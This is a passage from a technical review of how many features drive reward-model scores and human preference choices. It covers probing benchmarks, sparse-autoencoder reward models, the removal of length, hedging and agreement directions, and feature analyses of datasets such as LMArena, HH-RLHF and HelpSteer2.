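A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from φ while the rest of the network stays fixed. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MRMBench, a benchmark of six probing tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The labels come from two existing datasets of human ratings. Each task has roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. In the easier version, each task has only two classes, such as "succinct" and "verbose".

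The best reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.6% over the six tasks, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary chat version, which had no reward training. Most of the information the probes could detect was therefore present before reward training. Reward training made the largest difference to harmlessness, which rose from 80.4% to 90.9%.

Even these figures may overstate what φ contains. Five of the reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and several scored 82.2% on verbosity. Most likely, about 91% of the complexity examples belong to one class and the probe always predicted it. Two unrelated models, UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B, also have nearly the same six accuracies, with five of them in a shifted order, which is hard to explain unless both probes were predicting the larger class. If so, the chat model's 89.1% on complexity is worse than always predicting that class.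 The harmlessness results are more informative because accuracies range from 54.5% to 90.9%.

Huo and colleagues report that reward models with better probe scores produce better chatbots, and that reward models often have difficulty representing all six dimensions at once. To find out which dimensions a particular score relies on, they propose finding the typical vectors for each label of an attribute, such as harmful and harmless, and measuring how close a new answer's vector is to each. They take a short distance to mean that the score relies heavily on that attribute.

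But this distance doesn't involve the head. Two reward models with the same φ and different heads would get identical explanations, even if one head rewarded harmlessness and the other gave it no weight. The distance may well indicate whether an answer resembles the ones used to build the probe, so it could be a useful measure of confidence, but it can't explain a score.

### Counting sparse features

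Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for features without choosing them in advance. Zhang and colleagues built one into a reward model, SARM. They first trained the autoencoder on 50 million text sequences, using hidden states from halfway through a Llama network. They then discarded the later layers, kept the autoencoder's encoder fixed, and trained the earlier layers and a new head on 80,000 preference pairs. The score is a weighted sum:

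r(x,y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_Mz_M

Here z_i is the activation of feature i. All but the k largest activations become zero, so at most k features can contribute to any one score.

A version with 49,152 features scored 62.0 on RewardBench 2 when k, the number of active features, was 48, and 62.5 when k was 144. With k at 240, the paper reports an overall score of 62.9, but the six category scores average 61.7, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. Either way, a fivefold increase in active features changed the score by less than a point. The sparse design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, since the largest version, built from an 8-billion-parameter network, scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for the conventional Skywork model.

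However, each answer can activate a different 48 features, so the model as a whole may use thousands.

The layer the features came from had a much larger effect. At layer 10 the overall score was only 53.6, but the safety score was already 82.9, close to the 84.9 at layer 14. Between layers 10 and 14, the factuality score rose from 49.9 to 55.6, and the focus score, which tests whether an answer stays on topic, rose from 67.5 to 82.4. Spotting a dangerous answer apparently requires less processing than the other judgements, which fits the high safety accuracy of reward models on RM-Bench.

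Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o name features from the texts that activated them. "Calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations" have positive weights, while "derogatory and offensive" and "harmful actions and advice" have negative ones. The names describe the features only loosely. One of the three sample texts for ethical considerations is an invitation to ask further questions, and one for derogatory content is a mild joke about three men in a bar. A feature that partly responds to polite closing lines could raise the scores of answers with no ethical content.

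Even with a fixed encoder, a feature that had one clear meaning in ordinary text may combine several attributes by the end of reward training. The layers below the encoder continue to train, so they can learn to feed useful information into whichever features the encoder has.

In another experiment, multiplying the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant raised the scores of safe answers to safety prompts and hardly changed the scores of other answers. In a weighted sum, changing one weight can only affect answers in which that feature is active, so the result means that this feature is active mostly in safe answers. A developer could use such a feature to adjust one attribute without retraining.

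In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used sparse features to choose directions in a network that they didn't retrain. For each feature of an existing autoencoder, they compared how often it was active in chosen and in rejected answers. They kept the 128 features most associated with chosen answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. They then measured how far each hidden state pointed along those 256 directions and trained a small network to turn the measurements into a score.

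| Input to the small network | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

The selected directions score within 0.3 points of the full hidden state, which is less than the sampling error on about 1,000 test examples. But random directions score only 1.4 to 2.9 points lower. Each random direction mixes everything in the hidden state, and a few hundred of them can preserve most of the information needed for an easy distinction. These tasks are narrow, and the network represents safety and truthfulness strongly, so the result probably doesn't extend to a general reward model.

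Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell with fewer than 128 features of each kind and stopped improving with more. When they used the scores to filter training data for a chatbot, the sparse version gave slightly better results than the full hidden state on all three tasks, for example 79.9% against 78.7% on safety. They attribute this to the chatbot's answers differing from those used to train the reward model, which affected the full hidden state more than the selected directions.

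The numbers from these experiments look comparable, but they count different things.

| Method | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | about 50 | Components that serve many tastes, with weights refitted for each |
| Zhang and colleagues | 48 | Features active in one answer, out of 49,152 |
| Liu and colleagues | 256 | Selected directions that feed one narrow score |

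None of these numbers counts the attributes a person would list, partly because one attribute may be spread over many sparse features.

### Removing a direction

Studies of representations can also test cause and effect by deleting part of φ and scoring the answer again. *One Bias After Another* describes a simple method. To find a direction for hedging, the researchers average φ over many hedged answers, subtract the average for the same answers without the hedge, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p. They then remove it from every answer's vector:

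φ′ = φ − (p·φ)p

With a linear head, the new score is

w·φ′ = w·φ − (p·φ)(w·p)

The change in score is the product of p·φ, which is how strongly the answer expresses the attribute, and w·p, which is how much weight the head puts on that direction. A probe measures only p·φ, so p can identify hedged answers perfectly even if w·p is zero and removing the direction changes no score.

The researchers removed the length direction and measured the effect on their maths test of length. The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, before and after the removal.

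| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-based | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Allen AI's Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

Without its length direction, the older DeBERTa model did no better than chance on either wordy or concise solutions, so its scores on these problems had depended only on length. Removing the length direction from three of the newer models restored much or most of the accuracy they had lost on wordy solutions and did not reduce their accuracy on concise ones. The Skywork Llama model's improvement was not statistically significant.

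Removing the hedging direction revealed that the effect of hedging on the Skywork Llama model's scores depended on whether the model could pick out the correct answer. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the original model scored a direct correct answer above a hedged correct answer 98.8% of the time when it could pick out the correct answer, and 87.2% of the time when it couldn't. After the removal, the figures were 74.3% and 23.1%. The penalty for hedging had been hiding this dependence, so a feature count made before the removal would have missed it.

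The same method can also remove useful information. When the researchers removed directions for stated confidence, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Skywork Llama model. Removing half of each direction left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35.

Removing several of these directions at once lowered the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only about one percentage point, from around 70%. Most of their ability to rank answers therefore doesn't depend on simple directions for length, position or hedging. This is some of the best evidence that a few surface features don't explain everything a reward model does, at least for the newer models.

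The size of the scores changed much more than the rankings. In the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen model, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank from 10.7 to 5.5 points, while accuracy stayed at 85.4%. In another Skywork model, removing the hedging direction alone cut the gap from 20.2 to 5.2, with almost no loss of accuracy. Hedging lowers scores so strongly that its direction probably overlaps with w, so removing it mostly rescales the scores. This direction would count as the most important in the model if judged by score variance, even though the model ranks answers almost as accurately without it.

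### Entangled biases

*One Bias After Another* classifies length, hedging and position as low-complexity biases, which a developer can reduce by removing simple directions. It classifies agreement with the user and sensitivity to a language model's writing style as high-complexity biases, which resist this method.

There is strong evidence that agreement is one of the features that drive scores. Removing the agreement direction from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen model reduced how often it accepted wrong suggestions on one set of questions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often the model accepted correct suggestions on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In Allen AI's model, the removal increased agreement with wrong answers to maths problems from 75.6% to 88.7%.

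A further test suggests why. The researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, was between 0.49 and 0.77 across the five models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The final vector seems to represent whether a response agrees with the user much better than whether that agreement is justified, so removing a single direction cannot eliminate unjustified agreement without also affecting justified agreement.

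The researchers measured writing style by how much more probable an answer is under a given language model than under other language models. All five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37, though few raters would list resemblance to Qwen as a reason for their ratings. Across ten language models, the average size of the correlation was only about 0.1, which corresponds to 1% of the variation in how answers rank.

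The evidence that style is entangled is weaker. A linear classifier identified style with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction reduced this to 0.53 to 0.62. For length, the AUC fell from a range of 0.84 to 1.00 to a range of 0.51 to 0.77. By that test, style reduces to a single direction about as well as length does, although it is harder to detect. The paper's claim that removing a style direction couldn't work is a prediction, because it gives no results for scores after the removal.

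### What a model represents and what its score uses

A reward model can represent an answer's length accurately even when its scores depend little on length. In the four newer models, a linear classifier could tell long answers from short ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.996. Yet when length was correlated with score across 64 answers to each of several hundred ordinary prompts, the average within-prompt correlation was only −0.06 to 0.13. The DeBERTa model represented length least clearly, with an AUC of 0.84, but its scores depended on length the most, with correlations of 0.17 on the ordinary prompts and 0.30 on maths problems.

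Length still affects the newer models' scores, though. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen model had a correlation of only 0.07 on ordinary prompts, but removing its length direction changed its accuracy by 10 points when one solution was nearly three times as long as the other.

Among more typical answers, length had very little effect on the newer models' choices. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a maths problem, removing the length direction raised the average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. Accuracy for the other four models changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

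Experiments by Luo and colleagues show the same separation for an attribute that people value. On pairs that differ in user-friendliness, the trained Gemma head scored 0.506, which is about chance, while a single direction in the same φ scored 0.798. The network therefore represented something closely related to user-friendliness, but the head, trained on 550,000 pairs, made no effective use of it.

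How to fix a reward model with a low feature count depends on whether φ already represents the missing attribute. If it does, new weights on the existing vector may be enough, and a few labelled pairs can sometimes supply them. If it doesn't, as seems to be nearly the case for justified agreement, the network itself needs further training. But examining φ can't establish whether the original head failed to learn a preference for user-friendliness or correctly learned that the people and models who labelled the pairs hadn't rewarded it. That requires analysing the labellers' choices.

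## How many features predict the human choices

Researchers can analyse raters' choices with much the same tools they use on reward scores. If the choices depend on only a few attributes, a short list of attributes should predict them about as well as a trained reward model does.

A short list of features might also be enough because the answers differ in only a few ways. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes measurable from expressed preferences. A measurable preference is an attribute that differs between the paired answers of a dataset, so that the choices could reveal a preference about it. If both answers in every pair are polite, nobody can learn from the choices whether raters value politeness. An expressed preference is an attribute that predicts which answer the raters chose.

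In two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators got the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers come from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with "diverse values" to each prompt. These differ in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or give practical steps, but their style is fairly constant. The number of expressed preferences found in either dataset therefore depends partly on how its developers generated the answers, which is one reason some newer datasets aim for wider variation.

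### Thirty-two features against a trained reward model

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. Besides PRISM and Community Alignment, these include Reddit upvotes, HH-RLHF (the Anthropic comparisons that Revel and colleagues used), and votes from LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots.

For each pair, they computed a general-purpose text embedding of each answer, a vector of 1,536 numbers, and subtracted one from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each dataset to express these differences as combinations of 32 features, with about four active in a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of it and negative when answer B does.

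GPT-5 described each feature after reading five pairs in which it was strongly active. A smaller model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if those judgements correlated with the feature's actual values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When they used the top 32 principal components instead, only 4.9 passed, so the autoencoder's features are much easier to put into words.

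To find the expressed preferences, they fitted a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ)

Here z_j is the value of feature j, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the logistic function. The coefficient β_j measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between answers of equal length.

They also predicted the choices from all the features together and compared these predictions with those of a reward model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama network they fine-tuned on the same choices. The table shows the AUC for each (random guessing scores 0.5). The last column is the features' gain over 0.5 divided by the reward model's gain.

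| Dataset | Reward model | Full embeddings | 32 features | Share of reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

The features achieve an average of 67% of the reward model's gain and 84% of the full embeddings' gain across the five datasets with separately published figures.

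A 67% share of the gain in AUC corresponds to a smaller share of the variance, because the gain is roughly proportional to a correlation when AUC is near 0.5, and the share of variance is the square of a correlation. By this rough conversion, the features reproduce a little under half of the variation in preference that the reward model captures. The share is about 86% for LMArena and 9% for HH-RLHF.

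The answer depends heavily on the dataset. On LMArena, a reward model has learned little about these choices beyond what 32 features can reproduce, as the narrow-choices explanation predicts. On HH-RLHF, the reward model has evidently learned a great deal that the features miss.

### The missing third

The number of features is probably not the main reason for the gap. Full embeddings achieve only 77% of the reward model's gain, so 23 of the 33 missing percentage points are lost before the autoencoder compresses the embeddings.

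Movva and colleagues also tried autoencoders with up to 128 features, but the average AUC did not improve. On Community Alignment, the larger autoencoder produced 72 distinct features that could be described reliably, compared with 24 for the smaller one. The answers therefore differ in dozens of ways that a person could name, but the extra features don't seem to help predict the choices. The missing signal is thus unlikely to consist of many small features within the embeddings, though it could consist of many small features that the embeddings don't represent.

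The researchers suggest that the explanation is correctness relative to the prompt, which is hard to detect from the answers alone. Results on HH-RLHF give this some support. Adding terms for interactions between prompt and answer raised the AUC of the embeddings from 0.647 to 0.674, which recovers about 9% of the reward model's gain. A reward model can also learn thresholds and combinations of attributes that a linear regression can't express.

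The analysis also excludes questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where correctness probably matters most. The researchers removed them because correctness might dominate the choices and text embeddings are unlikely to encode it, though they didn't test that assumption about the embeddings. Liu and colleagues found that style overrode content in reward models most often in mathematics and programming. Because the analysis excludes these prompts, it remains unclear whether human raters make the same mistakes there.

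### Shared and conflicting preferences

Across the datasets, raters prefer direct, on-topic answers, and they prefer structured formatting to plain paragraphs. On Community Alignment, directness raises an answer's predicted win rate by 36 percentage points, and using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers it by 48.

Most of the other preferences are specific to one dataset. The table gives some of them, with length held constant.

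| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
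| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The sustainability result shows how a feature's name can mislead. The Community Alignment annotators probably rejected answers that mentioned sustainability because it was irrelevant to the request. In the published examples, someone asks for help building a website and the rejected answer recommends a host that runs on renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A single preference for relevance may be counted as several topic features, which would make the choices look more complicated than they are. A reward model trained on these pairs could also learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

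To compare preferences directly, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. A critical stance raised it on Reddit and lowered it on Community Alignment. Informality raised it on LMArena, but on PRISM it had the largest negative effect of the 12 features.

Developers often train one reward model on several such datasets. Opposing preferences may then partly cancel, and the reward model may give little weight to an attribute that both groups of raters cared about. It would fail to learn the raters' preferences even if every rater's choices were clear.

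A reward model trained on LMArena votes learned the voters' preferences about refusals so well that its safety accuracy suffered. It got 8.9% on the safety section of RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25%. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. Accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the other sections.

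Some annotators explained their choices in writing. In 60.4% of 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the four active features. For four randomly chosen inactive features, the figure was 33.3%. The features therefore reflect some of the reasons people give, although the regressions can't show that the features cause the choices.

### Lists of principles and reasons

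Other researchers have described human choices with fewer features. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* also applies sparse autoencoders to text embeddings, using six datasets, and reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the signal that the embeddings can predict. Like the 84% figure, this result excludes any signal in the choices that the embeddings miss.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) looks for written principles that let a language model reproduce the human choices. A language model reads each pair of outputs and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges similar principles, tests each one on the data, and keeps those that get more choices right than wrong. GPT-4o then uses the remaining principles to judge new pairs.

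On the AlpacaEval dataset, GPT-4o with such a list matched human choices about as well as GPT-4o with no list. GPT-4o already had a good idea of what people like, so this result doesn't show that the list captures the choices. In a harder test, with all the human choices reversed, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with one. Reversing the verdicts GPT-4o gave without a list would have produced about 73% agreement, so the list captures less about the choices than GPT-4o's own overall sense of quality does.

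Findeis and colleagues also tested principles individually. In the next table, "applies" is the share of pairs where the principle was relevant, and "correct" is the share of those pairs where it favored the human choice.

| Select the answer that... | LMArena: applies | LMArena: correct | PRISM: applies | PRISM: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 97.1% | 57.1% | 96.9% | 57.7% |
| has a numbered list | 45.5% | 62.3% | 17.7% | 71.6% |
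| is general and vague | 9.6% | 26.8% | 23.1% | 26.1% |
| takes a definitive stance without nuance | 11.4% | 57.1% | 31.2% | 49.1% |
| puts neutrality before information | 10.2% | 40.8% | 46.2% | 58.0% |

None of these principles predicts much alone. Choosing numbered lists on PRISM and guessing on the other pairs would get about 54% of all choices right. Choosing the longer answer would get just under 58%.

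Findeis and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Hosking and colleagues that annotators sometimes favour assertive answers over truthful ones. In the larger datasets, this preference depended on the setting. Definitive answers did slightly better than average on LMArena but no better than average on PRISM. HH-RLHF annotators disliked uncertainty, and a reward model trained on their choices could well learn to reward confidence. But neither analysis tested whether the confident answers were correct, so the preference may partly be for correct answers.

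Movva and colleagues compared their features with lists from Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets. For each dataset, they put the top ten from each method into one regression, and between 8 and 13 of the twenty were statistically significant. So at least that many attributes have a detectable association with the choices after accounting for the others, though with datasets this large, some of those associations may be tiny.

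In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o to list preferences that might explain each human choice in 18,319 LMArena comparisons. This produced 4,469 distinct phrases, which they grouped into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that occurred in at least 1% of comparisons. Clarity appeared in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29%, and conciseness and relevance in 15% each.

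The 21 categories contain over 89% of the 4,469 phrases. The paper's abstract describes this figure as the share of preference variation captured across individuals, but it doesn't measure variance in the choices or differences between people. The number of categories depends on the 1% cut-off.

Fifty people were then shown some of the comparisons, including which answer had won, and selected reasons that could explain the choice. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" only 8.35% of the time. This makes the reasons plausible, but a reason that sounds right once the winner is known may not predict the winner in advance. For example, clarity can't predict which answer will win if both are clear.

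Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived their 15 dimensions of chatbot answers from a language model's reasons, but didn't collect human choices between those answers. The 6.2% of variance that the dimensions account for therefore doesn't show whether 15 are enough to predict which answers people prefer.

### Formatting and vocabulary in French votes

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) examined surface features in more detail, using about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 chatbots. The votes came from Compar:IA, a chatbot comparison site run by the French government. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with terms for each chatbot's overall strength and for each feature. Each feature's coefficient measures its association with winning after accounting for which chatbots wrote the answers.

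The table shows how much a difference of one standard deviation in each formatting feature raises the odds of winning. The last column comes from a slightly smaller set of votes and a fit with 13 features, including length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With all 13 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
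| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The estimates shrink because the features tend to occur together. An answer with headers usually has bold text and lists too, so counting these as three independent features would overstate the total. In the full fit, length added 8.3% to the odds of being chosen. Varied vocabulary, measured as the share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch, had the strongest positive association. It added 16.8% to the odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of being chosen to about 54%.

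Length and seven language measures add very little to prediction once the model includes formatting and chatbot identity. The complete model classified 64.2% of the votes correctly, compared with 63.7% for formatting plus length and 63.5% for formatting without length or language features. These figures come from the votes used to fit the model. They also include the 116 terms for chatbot strength, and Zilinskas and colleagues don't report the accuracy of those terms alone, so the 63.5% can't be attributed to formatting alone.

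How much the features matter also varies with the length of the conversation. In the formatting-only model, bold text raised the odds by 30.1% when people voted after a single message but by only 7.4% after a longer conversation. Perhaps people rely less on formatting when they have seen more of a chatbot's work. However, users decide whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

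It is also unclear whether the preference for formatting is a mistake. Chatbots that format more tend to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60). If formatting were only distracting voters, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to independent tests of capability. Instead, the adjusted ranking correlated slightly less with each of the seven benchmarks the researchers tried, although every difference was within the margin of error.

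### When correctness dominates

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset, which covers the same five attributes as Nvidia's earlier HelpSteer dataset, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* how each attribute correlates with helpfulness and how well the raters agree. They measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

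| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement at first | Agreement in final data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | | | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.342 | 0.548 |

Correctness alone explains 89% of the variance in HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings (r = 0.943). The participation ratio of the two ratings is 1.06, so they behave almost as a single rating. Correctness is a judgment about an answer's content, not a surface feature such as its length in characters, which has a correlation of only 0.08 with helpfulness.

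The correlation of 0.943 between the two attributes probably comes partly from how people rate answers. A weighted kappa of about 0.79 behaves much like a correlation of 0.79 between two raters. If each score averages three raters and the errors in the two attributes are independent, random error should keep the correlation between the attributes below about 0.92. The observed correlation is higher, so the errors in the two attributes must be partly shared. A rater who thinks too highly of an answer probably scores it too high on both attributes.

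Coherence was a weaker predictor in the second dataset than in the first because there was less incoherence to detect. The average coherence rating rose to 3.64 out of 4 and the ratings varied less, so raters may still care about coherence as much as before.

HelpSteer2's raters barely responded to length, whereas visitors to LMArena tend to choose longer answers. The raters worked under much better conditions. At least three people rated each answer, reviewers checked their work, and the researchers and their contractor discarded about half of all the annotations. The form also asked about verbosity separately, which may have stopped raters from counting it as helpfulness. The prompts and answers differed too, so the conditions may not explain the whole difference. But the result suggests that people's choices don't have to depend on a few features of an answer's appearance.

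### Rater agreement as a limit on prediction

Disagreement between raters limits how well any list of features can predict their choices, because no model can predict choices made at random. The limit is somewhat higher than the rate at which two raters agree. Suppose each rater independently picks the better answer 80% of the time. Two raters then agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always picks the better answer matches any one rater 80% of the time.

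HelpSteer2 reports agreement on ratings, which can be roughly converted into agreement on choices by assuming that the ratings follow a bell curve. The initial figure for helpfulness, 0.465, implies that two raters would prefer the same answer in about 65% of pairs, and that a perfect model of their shared opinion would match one rater in about 74%. At the final figure of 0.791, these rates are about 79% and 85%. Some of the increase comes from discarding answers on which people disagreed, so the final rates overstate how predictable ordinary choices are.

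Given these limits, much of the gap between a perfect AUC of 1 and the values of around 0.7 to 0.8 in the work by Movva and colleagues may be due to noise rather than to missing reasons behind the raters' choices. On Community Alignment, their 3-billion-parameter reward model ranked 68.6% of pairs correctly, and an 8-billion-parameter model ranked 68.7%. Both may be near the limit for a model that doesn't know who the rater is. They could also share a weakness that more parameters don't fix.

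### Differences between raters

Some disagreement comes from stable differences in taste rather than noise. To measure these differences, Movva and colleagues gave each Community Alignment annotator a separate coefficient for each feature. They assumed that the coefficients for feature j follow a bell curve with mean β_j and standard deviation τ_j. A large τ_j means that annotators differ in how they respond to the feature.

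| Feature | Average effect β | Spread τ |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 |
| No discussion of food (among the lowest spreads) | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Annotators differ most on whether they prefer paragraphs or lists. The variance in this preference is more than three times that of the next feature, and the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. For the other features, most annotators lean the same way. For example, the preference for direct, practical suggestions averages 0.39 with a spread of 0.22, which implies that only about 4% of annotators dislike them.

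Adjusting the formatting coefficient for each annotator, based on 16 of their conversations, raised the AUC on their other choices by only 1.1%. Either individual taste accounts for a small part of the choices, or 16 conversations are too few to estimate it well.

*PersonaFeedback* (2025) examines choices between answers tailored to a particular user. A reward model scored the answers on HelpSteer2's five attributes, and none of the scores correlated much with the choices. Attributes that explain general helpfulness may therefore miss what makes an answer suit one person. Errors in the reward model's scores could also have weakened the correlations.

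### Low rank as a finding and as an assumption

Studies of many users often describe their preferences as low-rank. Rank here refers to a table with a row for each user, a column for each answer, and the user's score for that answer in each cell. If the table has rank 3, every row is a weighted sum of the same three rows, so three numbers per user are enough to describe how users differ.

*LoRe* (2025) builds this structure into its reward models. It represents each user's reward function as a combination of a few reward functions shared across users, so it can adapt to a new user from a few examples. It reports better predictions for unseen users than the methods it was compared with. This is good evidence that assuming low rank is useful when data are scarce, but it doesn't establish that people's preferences have low rank. A simple model can beat a more accurate one when there are too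 few examples to fit the accurate one.

Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly assume that a small set of factors drives most everyday choices, and they fix the number of dimensions in advance. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the user sets the maximum number of principles. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that lists of different principles may explain the same choices equally well.

To measure how many features predict human choices, researchers have to vary the number and check predictions on new choices. Movva and colleagues found that 128 features predicted no better than 32, although they chose 32 mainly to keep the features interpretable. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* also varied the number in its study of Community Alignment and found that one shared direction gave the whole gain. These measurements only show how many features the available data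 can support. With a few dozen noisy choices per person, a real difference in taste that affects one choice in fifty would be almost impossible to detect.

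## What comparison data can and cannot teach

Even if every rater weighs many attributes, a reward model trained on their choices can use fewer. The comparison pairs may not distinguish the attributes' effects, the network may measure some attributes poorly, or the raters may disagree. These problems have different remedies.

### Attributes that the pairs don't separate

With a linear head, the Bradley–Terry probability of a rater's choice is

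P(chosen over rejected) = σ(w·(φ_chosen − φ_rejected))

where σ is the logistic function. The weights therefore affect the likelihood only through differences between the two answers in a pair. If politeness never differs within a pair, weights of 0, 5 and −5 on it all fit the choices equally well. Training leaves that weight where it started, or shrinks it to zero if the developers penalise large weights.

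When accuracy and length always change together in the same proportion, the raters' choices determine only a combined weight for the two, and how that weight is split depends on the training procedure. If the weights start at zero and the entry for length varies twice as much as the entry for accuracy, gradient descent gives length twice the weight. Length then contributes four times as much as accuracy to the score, regardless of which one the raters cared about.

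Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Brown has smaller classes and comes earlier in the alphabet. A person immediately dismisses the alphabet as a reason, but the standard Bradley–Terry fit treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

The same limit applies across prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only when similar training comparisons connect the items or features. If the data compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, they give no direct basis for comparing a poem's score with a recipe's.

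Researchers can check for this problem without knowing which answers won. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) gives a test for models with feature weights. The test uses the rank of a matrix built from the features, any constraints on the weights, and the list of items compared.

In real data, attributes are more often nearly inseparable than perfectly inseparable. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) measures this with a quantity it calls connectivity. For any two scoring rules, it takes the ratio of how far they differ on the training pairs to how far they differ on the test answers. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. If it is zero, two rules can fit the training choices identically and still rank other answers differently. For a linear head, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of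 a covariance matrix, so it depends on the direction in which paired answers vary least. The paper's upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

Linear heads were trained on the internal vectors of a Llama chat model with 8 billion parameters, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. A Skywork reward model labelled the test pairs, which came from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

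| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average gap in score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit) | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

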